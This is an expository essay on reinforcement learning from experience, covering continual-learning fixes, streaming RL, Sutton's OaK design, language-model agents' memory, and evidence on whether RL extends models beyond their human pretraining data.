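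This small change eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on ImageNet. Penalising large weights, a simpler and older method, also kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation needed some of that penalty too in the ant experiments, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings. Loss of plasticity therefore seems to be a fault of standard training that is fairly easy to fix. It is less clear whether this is true of large language models, because a systematic study of them would have been too expensive. In a test with handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity, but even the biggest lost some.

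Sutton has told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is also "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments don't establish this, because the CIFAR-100 network was still trained on its old classes so that forgetting would not confuse the results. The algorithm could make forgetting worse, because the score it uses to choose which units to replace reflects only recent use. If a unit matters for walking in summer but is silent in winter, its score falls to 1% of its former level within about 460 updates, and it becomes a candidate for replacement.

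### Learning from each step only once

Most successful RL agents don't learn directly from a stream of experience, even when they receive one. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues stored its recent experience in a buffer and trained on random samples from it. Consecutive moments in a game look alike, so a sample from different times represents the game better, and averaging over many moments prevents one strange event from distorting the network. A streaming RL agent instead learns from each step as it happens and then discards it.

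Learning from one step at a time usually failed with deep networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) reduced the buffers of three standard algorithms to a single step and tested them on 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks. Typical performance was close to random play, even though they chose the best of 30 settings for every task. Two older algorithms designed for streams also failed with deep networks.

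The researchers' solution, Stream-X, has three parts. It rescales observations and rewards by their running averages and spreads, so that a score of 10,000 doesn't overwhelm the network. It keeps the signals within each layer on a similar scale and starts with few connections, which reduces interference between unlike situations. It also limits how far any weight can move in one step. If u is the proposed change to a weight, the rule is

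v ← max(βv, |u|), w ← w + αu/(v + ε)

where v records the largest recent proposal and decays slowly through β, a number just below 1. The constant ε only prevents division by zero, so the weight w never moves by more than the step size α. Suppose the usual proposal is 0.1 and a freak event produces one of 50. The weight still moves by at most α. The price is that the next ordinary proposals have 500 times less effect than usual, until v has decayed.

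Without a buffer, the agent also needs another way to credit earlier decisions. It keeps a record of them, called an eligibility trace, which fades by a factor of γλ at every step. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.8, a prediction error changes the value estimate for a situation ten steps back by about 10% as much as it changes the estimate for the latest situation. The estimate for a situation a hundred steps back barely changes, so for longer delays the agent still depends on its value function.

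With one group of settings per algorithm, Stream-X often matched the standard methods that use buffers. It also adapted better when a simulated ant had to walk on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. The ant trained with Stream-X recovered after each switch, and its average return on each surface was higher on the fifth visit than on the first. An agent with a buffer of a million steps collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Old data in the buffer may explain the initial collapse but not the failure to recover, since new data soon filled the buffer. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the streaming ant remembered its earlier gait or learned it again each time.

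They also tested the method on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, where an agent learned the video game Pong from the screen image and raised its share of wins from about 45% to 97%. In another test, a physical ant robot learned over 11 hours to face in a given direction while people and other machines moved around the laboratory. Its task was much simpler than housework, though, and the system interrupted the stream of experience every two minutes by returning the robot to a random position.

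Discarding experience is also wasteful when experience is hard to collect. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) says the field moved to buffers partly because reusing data is efficient. It also reports that robots still have difficulty learning to walk on four legs or handle objects from scratch in a stream. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn a model of its environment while it learns the task. It could then practise on the model's predictions instead of stored records.

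### Sutton's OaK design

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's plan for an agent that keeps learning from one unbroken stream of experience. An option is a skill with a stopping rule, such as "turn the handle and push until the door is open". The knowledge is a set of predictions about what happens when the agent uses its options. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk by Sutton, describes a five-step cycle that builds both the options and the knowledge.

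Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for each cup it brings from the kitchen. It first constructs features, which are quantities computed from its observations and from older features. One feature might be high when a door is open. If that feature seems useful, the robot sets itself the subproblem of making it high, and by trial and error it learns an option for opening doors. It then learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when the option stops, how long that will take and how much reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it uses the model to plan.

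Suppose opening the door takes 20 steps and fetching a cup from behind it takes another 30, while going round by the corridor takes 120. With γ = 0.99, a cup is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1 through the door and 10 × 0.99¹²⁰ = 3.0 by the corridor. The robot can compare the two routes with a few predictions. If it planned one movement at a time and had ten movements to choose from, it would face 10⁵⁰ possible sequences for the door route alone.

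The agent then uses its options and models to form new features, such as "there is a door here that I can open", and the cycle repeats at a higher level. All parts of the agent keep learning, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. In principle, this lets weights that hold lasting knowledge change slowly while others adapt quickly.

OaK would also ease the problem of delayed reward. The robot may fetch a cup only once a day, but it can practise opening doors whenever it passes one. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton compared this to play (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again. Nobody had set the baby these problems, and Sutton argued that no designer could build all such problems into an agent in advance.

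The design is still mostly a plan. It needs networks that can learn continually without failing and a good way to generate new features from old ones. Sutton told the audience "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples. It also isn't clear how an agent would pick the few useful subproblems from an enormous number of possible ones. If most of the features it pursues are useless, it will use its one stream of experience to learn pointless skills.

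### The big world argument

Sutton and Javed think an agent has to do all this while in use because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge of it is always an approximation. Sutton pointed out at MIT that other people alone make this true, because each has a mind as complex as one's own. An agent that can't represent the whole world should keep adjusting its approximation to fit the part it is in.

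The argument applies even if the world never changes. For example, a courier might be able to remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets and work in a different district of 100 streets each month. If the courier always remembers the same streets, however well chosen, they know on average 1% of the current district. A courier who learns each new district in three days and forgets the last one knows every street for the remaining 27 days of a 30-day month. Forgetting is therefore sometimes the right policy, though a courier who soon returns to a district has to learn it again.

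This is a good argument for learning after deployment, but it doesn't show that the learning has to change the weights. The courier could carry a map, and a language model with fixed weights can search the web, read a company's files or consult its own notes. A map helps less with skills that a written description doesn't convey, such as riding a bicycle through traffic. How much the big world argument counts against present language models therefore depends on how much of what they need to learn fits into notes.

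### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton wrote in the announcement that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan while it acts, using 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

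Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver joined as a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind, is known mainly for its funding. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn calls Europe's largest seed investment ever. By September it had hired six senior colleagues with the title of cofounder. Its investors Huang and Lin write that it is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience.

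Both companies want agents that learn by acting, but they face different problems because they disagree about simulation. Silver's agent is meant to learn in a world built for it. If that world is software, the company can restart it and run many copies, which removes most of the difficulties of a single stream. The big world argument is then the main objection, because the agent may master the simulation and still be unprepared for whatever its builders left out. Sutton and Javed avoid that gap by having their agent learn from the real world, but it gets little experience and no second attempts. The only simulator they accept is one the agent builds itself, which is the role of the model in OaK.

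Oak Lab's published research so far concerns one component of OaK. Its first research post uses noisy data streams to compare ordinary gradient descent with methods that learn a separate step size for each weight. It doesn't test whether an agent can invent useful subproblems. Ineffable's staff have a longer research record. Three of them worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and one of them, Junhyuk Oh, was first author on the DiscoRL paper. Both projects trained their agents in games, which can be restarted at will.

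### How language-model agents keep what they learn

Agents based on language models mostly learn on the job by writing things down. The model's weights stay fixed, while the surrounding software saves notes, procedures and records that the model can read later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well this works in office jobs. Professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the fixes that a processor design needs, diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes to the company's old version, prepares a security review and writes a warning for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a hidden checklist before moving on to the next assignment, and it keeps its notes from one task to the next.

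Claude Code with Opus 5 scored highest of the 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. It was allowed one revision after a failure, with a hint about what had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. Both companies have since released newer models, so these scores are probably no longer the best possible.

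The low scores understate how often the agents pass the assignments they attempt, because a failure ends the task and all later assignments count as failed. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete 24% of the tasks and pass 46% of the assignments, which is close to the best agent's results. So the best agent's chance of passing each assignment it attempted seems to have stayed roughly constant along the sequence. Its notes may not have helped, or they may have helped just enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Testing this would require giving the same agents the same assignments with their notes erased.

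Training can make a model better at writing useful notes. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used one small model to act in simple simulated worlds and another to read the record and write advice for the next tasks. The actor had only one attempt at each task before moving on to a new one, because many real tasks can't be repeated, as when a cook ruins the only ingredients. After RL training, the adviser did better than an untrained one on most types of task that it hadn't seen before. But to train the adviser, the researchers ran the same tasks repeatedly with different advice and rewarded whatever worked best.

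### Patel's argument about practice in bulk

That experiment fits a pattern Patel describes in the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that RL works well today only when a computer can check the result and developers can repeat the attempt many times. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a programming task. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop's website is just as easy, but the shop would soon block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Patel thinks this helps explain why models were slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code. With a lot of work, developers can build copies of popular websites, but they can't copy an election, a lawsuit or the first years of a company.

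AI companies are betting that training a model on enough repeatable tasks will teach it to learn any subject quickly within a single session. Patel treats this as an open question. A few months later, models with fixed weights worked out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people, which is evidence in the companies' favour. However, those games take far less time than building a business. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that if progress stalled, his default explanation would be a lasting gap between simulation and reality, together with unsolved continual learning. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent.

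Keeping everything in the session is also limited by memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it has read, whereas its weights hold only 0.075 bits per token of training text. A session of a million tokens would therefore take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model. Newer designs compress this memory, but Patel argues that models should extract a few lessons and store them in their weights, since people don't get better at a job by remembering every day in full.

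The usual way of changing weights needs more data than a single stream of experience provides. Patel's example of a model that already learns during use is Cursor's tool for predicting a programmer's next edit, which learns the same thing from over 400 million requests a day. One office can give a model far less data about its own procedures. He therefore favours on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as a teacher. A copy without that context attempts tasks, and training moves the copy's probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. This needs no separate reward and gives feedback on every token instead of only once at the end.

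The method may not keep working when it is repeated. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, trained small models to research questions on the web, turned the models' attempts into written lessons, distilled the lessons into the weights and repeated the process with the updated models. Performance clearly improved in the first round but declined in later rounds, and with lessons about particular cases it fell below that of the original model. About three quarters of those lessons mentioned specific websites, which were little use for new questions.

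General principles lasted longer than particular cases. Showing the teacher only the lessons relevant to each step also helped. After three rounds, the model answered prematurely 64% of the time when the teacher saw all the lessons at every step, but never when it saw only the relevant ones. Training was most stable when the student learned from the teacher's own complete attempts. This is a problem for Patel's proposal, in which the teacher corrects the student's attempts. Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher can only suggest the best next move from a bad position. Patel anticipates this in a footnote and suggests that the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. Chen and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more stable.

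Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of the work it has seen and practises there between sessions. EfficientZero did something similar when it learned Atari games from two hours of play, and planning in OaK has the same purpose. Dreaming would give an agent with one stream of experience the repetition that the stream lacks. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and use distillation or dreaming to store what it learned in its weights. But a simulated office is much harder to build than a simulated Atari game, and a model that practises in an inaccurate simulation will also learn the simulation's errors.

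## Can learning from experience take a language model beyond its human data?

Silver and Sutton (2025) cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 as early signs of the era of experience. Both systems started from networks trained on human text and then learned from automatic checks of their own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage gives a model abilities it could not get from human text or only makes it use existing abilities more reliably.

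### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. A faulty translation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever it happened to state.
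2. A network learned to imitate the steps of human proofs. Given an unfinished proof, it suggests next steps and estimates how many remain.
3. A search modelled on AlphaZero's tried out those steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones.
4. Every proof or disproof that the search found became training data for the network, which then helped the search reach harder statements.

Each step has a reward of −1, so a twelve-step proof has a return of −12, which pushes the agent toward short proofs. A step can split a goal into several subgoals. All of them must be proved, so the search scores the step by its hardest subgoal.

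According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more. In July 2024, it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and practised on them first. That took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for the whole exam. People had also translated the contest problems by hand into Lean, a formal language for writing proofs.

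AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn much more from a proof checker than from the human proofs it started with. People still supplied the million problems and the definitions in Lean's library, so AlphaProof found new proofs for questions that people already thought worth asking.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Unlike AlphaProof, R1-Zero, the preliminary version of DeepSeek-R1, had no human proofs to imitate and no search procedure. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper describes a training stage with problems and final answers but no worked solutions. The base model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, each with reasoning followed by an answer. An automatic rule rewarded correct answers and use of the required format.

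The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes every token in an attempt with a positive A more likely, and every token in one with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The group's average does the work that a learned value function does in older RL methods.

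Training did not reward the model for reasoning well, but its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked and revised its work. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 86.7%. The reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on examples of reasoning. It then alternated between RL and training the model to imitate its own best attempts, as Lambert describes.

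R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason at length without imitating worked solutions in its last stage of training. But it had already been trained on trillions of tokens, many of them written by people explaining mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's base model sometimes rechecked its work before it received any reward.

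### Many attempts by the base model

Yue and colleagues tested directly whether RL adds abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models with the same models after RL on verifiable rewards, using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

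pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has an easy problem and a hard one. The base model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. RL raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to 0.1%. The two models then score as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The RL-trained model is three times as good as the base model with one attempt, but worse with seven or more. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with many. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the reasoning that the RL-trained models produced. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL on verifiable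 rewards sharpens abilities that come from the base model, and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Under the formula for A, training can only reinforce successes that occur, so a method that works once in a thousand attempts rarely gets reinforced. Training on other problems may make it rarer still.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the base models' successful reasoning. Luck alone doesn't explain the result, since coding problems require a program that passes a set of tests, which is much harder to guess.

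The result's implications for the era of experience depend on how one defines a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would solve every problem, and the claim that training can't take a model beyond its base is trivially true. For the few hundred attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed, it's a substantial claim about how many attempts a model needs. A user with a reliable checker could get the same answers from the base model by sampling more times. But if RL raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two, the user gains something the base model could not have provided in practice.

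Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, can add new patterns of reasoning. This poses a difficulty for Silver and Sutton's argument, because training with reward didn't widen a model's range in these experiments, while imitation did. But the experiments don't show how the stronger model got its abilities, and some of the most widely used teacher models had learned by RL.

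### Longer training and self-set problems

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct reply, which is that earlier RL runs were too short and too narrow. Researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The training objective penalizes the model for drifting from the reference policy π₀, so they periodically replaced π₀ with the current model to stop the penalty from holding it near its starting point. On some kinds of puzzle, the trained model did well where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got.

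The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, pass@k at high k did not improve or fell. The results in ProRL and in Yue and colleagues' paper therefore agree more than the two papers' conclusions do. RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve on tasks that its earlier training covered poorly, but on tasks that the training covered well, it mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The starting model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show what RL would add to a model trained only on human text.

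*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the human-written problems instead. One model sets and solves tasks about short Python programs, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. The computer runs the program to get the right answer. If the model solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns 1 − s for setting it, or nothing if s is 0. For example, a task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This rewards problems that are hard but within reach, much as self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength.

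With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on average across code and mathematics than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems written by people. The result supports Silver and Sutton's view that an agent can produce its own training data as it improves. But it doesn't answer Yue and colleagues' objection, because the model started from ordinary pretraining and sharpening would also improve scores on single attempts.

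### Chess models with a known history

Nobody can say exactly what a large base model has read, which makes it hard to prove that any ability is new. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided the problem by training small language models on chess alone. Their models, with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, went through the same three stages as a commercial one:

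- **Pretraining.** The model predicted the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary had only 81 tokens, and four of them described a move.
- **Imitation of reasoning.** For each chess puzzle, a pretrained model generated several plausible continuations. The new model learned to write these out, then commit to the best line. Its reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves.
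- **RL.** The model practised on puzzles and earned 1 if every move in its solution was correct, and 0 otherwise.

The model earns the reward only if every move in the puzzle is correct. A model that finds each correct move 70% of the time solves a five-move puzzle 17% of the time, and raising the per-move rate to 80% raises the solve rate to 33%. A modest improvement per move can therefore look like a large jump in the final score.

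Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted a simple law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R is the success rate on a single attempt, L the pretraining loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts new games), N the model's size, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation spent on RL, and C₀ a fixed reference amount of computation. For a given model, each tenfold increase in C raises R by g. A lower pretraining loss raises the starting level f, and more pretraining tokens make g larger. If g were 5 percentage points for one model and 8 for another, a hundredfold increase in RL computation would raise the first model's success rate by 10 points and the second's by 16. Models' loss before RL predicted their ranking after heavy RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

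The best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL depended on the budget's size. When compute was scarce, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's view of the direction of change, but it does not support skipping human data, at least with this method.

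AlphaZero used no human games and became far stronger at chess than any of these models. Its search gave it a target for every move, whereas Shen and colleagues' models got one number per puzzle. The finding that RL depends on good pretraining is therefore about how companies usually apply RL to language models, and it may not hold for other forms of RL.

The researchers also examined how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves in the experiment. One theory is that RL sharpens all preferences uniformly, by raising each move's probability to the same power α and rescaling. Suppose the model gives 50% to a bad move, 30% to the correct one and 20% to a third. With α = 3, the bad move rises to 78% and the correct one falls to 17%. Uniform sharpening thus helps where the model already prefers the correct move and hurts where it doesn't. Shen and colleagues found that RL sharpened preferences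 on average, but that a single α described the changes only moderately well.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move that had been nearly absent into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first. This explains why success on a single attempt kept rising while success within 16 attempts (pass@16) stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and in some cases fell slightly.

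Shen and colleagues present the rescued moves as evidence that RL does more than sharpen. But they counted a move as nearly absent if its probability was below 5%, and a move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Yue and colleagues would say the model could already find such a move. The result refutes uniform sharpening but leaves open whether RL can teach a model moves it couldn't already find. RL also made the models consider more alternatives at each point without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

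A smaller test in mathematics had similar results. The researchers saved 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each with the same RL. The versions with more pretraining improved faster and performed better at the end. The model is small, but the result makes it less likely that the law is specific to chess.

### How much can one success or failure teach?

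A check that reports only success or failure conveys at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. At p = 0.5 this is a full bit. At p = 0.01 it's 0.08 bits, and at p = 0.001 only 0.011, because the agent could have predicted the failure. By contrast, a model that assigns the right next token a typical probability of 47%, roughly what OpenAI's best released model achieves on code, gets about 1.1 bits from every token. Ten thousand tokens of human code therefore provide some 11,000 bits, and a ten-thousand-token attempt at a problem provides at most one.

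Small groups make it harder to learn from rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 98.4% chance of containing no successes. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so the advantage A is zero for each one and the model learns nothing from the group.

RL works despite this because a good base model needs few bits. If it has a thousand ways to approach a kind of problem and one is far better than the rest, picking that one out takes only about 10 bits. Most of the information in text is also useless for the task, such as a character's name or the writer's choice of synonym, while the reward always concerns success. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab froze a language model and trained only a tiny set of added weights. For RL, this worked as well as training the whole model, which suggests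 that the model had little information to store from RL.

Developers can also choose tasks from which the model can learn more. *Absolute Zero* does this by rewarding problems of moderate difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can overcome the limit Yue and colleagues described. If problems get harder only as the model improves, the success rate p stays high enough for the model to keep solving some of them.

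The same arithmetic shows that RL is an inefficient way to learn facts. A six-digit lock code contains only about 20 bits, which a model can read in one line of text but can't learn efficiently by guessing. The same may be true of skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a finished model doesn't add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it runs for about as long as pretraining did. It recommends including reasoning examples in pretraining from early on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes the usual division of labour, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge.

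However, a rare success can be used as training data. AlphaProof may have needed thousands of attempts to find a proof, but every step of that proof then served as a training example. A company can also collect the attempts that passed a check and use them to pretrain its next model, which then starts with methods that the previous one had to discover. Each round might only make the model more reliable at what its base model could already do, yet several rounds could take the models far from their original human data. Experiments that compare a base model with the same model after one round of RL can't detect this cumulative effect.

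### The record of pretraining loss

Outsiders could not easily check Silver and Sutton's claim that progress from human data was slowing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data. Silver and Sutton see predicting human data as a stage to move beyond.

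The measure is log-perplexity:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means that GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40% (the geometric mean). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scores 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

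The slowdown was real when Silver and Sutton described it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, the same month as their paper, had a loss of 0.902, hardly lower than GPT-4's two years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had reached 0.876, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. The loss began to fall faster in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

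Twelve days after Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer also released his company's loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also compared loss with a capability score, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The table gives some of the figures as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies use different data and units, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

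| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. This is some of the best evidence for Silver and Sutton's argument, because it shows large, general improvements that don't come from better prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among openly released reasoning models with equally good base models, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier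 (plausible range 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' models.

The gains from RL may be narrower than an average score implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting recent RL has not focused on. Longer reasoning arrived at the same time as heavier RL, so these data can't show how much each contributed to the speedup.

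It is less clear why pretraining sped up again in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Roughly calculated from the published points, its loss fell by about 0.027 a year from March 2023 to June 2024 and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026, an acceleration of 1.6 times, which is far less than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set is small. An artefact of OpenAI's test also couldn't explain why Anthropic's curve steepened.

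### Did people write the new data?

The faster fall in loss would count most heavily against Silver and Sutton if it came from human data. Neither company has published what its 2026 models trained on, but *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides evidence for the preceding years. Patel and Han paired each year's public model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data set, and trained small models using each pair. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, so progress in those years came largely from making better use of what people had written.

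Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models, which can tolerate low-quality text. They didn't test machine-written data, and they point out that filtering a fixed supply has limits. If machine-written data can't extend the supply, the main source of progress in pretraining will eventually stall.

Machines wrote much of the K2 model's pretraining text. Where that text only rephrases human writing, Silver and Sutton's objection to human data still applies. Where it records attempts that passed a check, the model is learning from an earlier model's experience, though it does so by predicting text. Silver and Sutton expected any fixed method of producing artificial data to fall behind a strong model, but a method that uses each new model to write the next one's data isn't fixed. A falling loss therefore shows that pretraining still works, but not whether the knowledge the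 model absorbs came from people or from earlier models.

### New theorems in autumn 2026

Silver and Sutton's simplest argument was that no data set contains a theorem nobody has thought of. Language models have since found many such theorems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

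Some of the results contradict what most experts had assumed. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long hypothesised that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than about n² steps for n numbers, and they used this hypothesis to show that many other problems would be hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes it with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and also refutes a similar hypothesis about shortest paths. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes AI solutions, released by OpenAI in November, to what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

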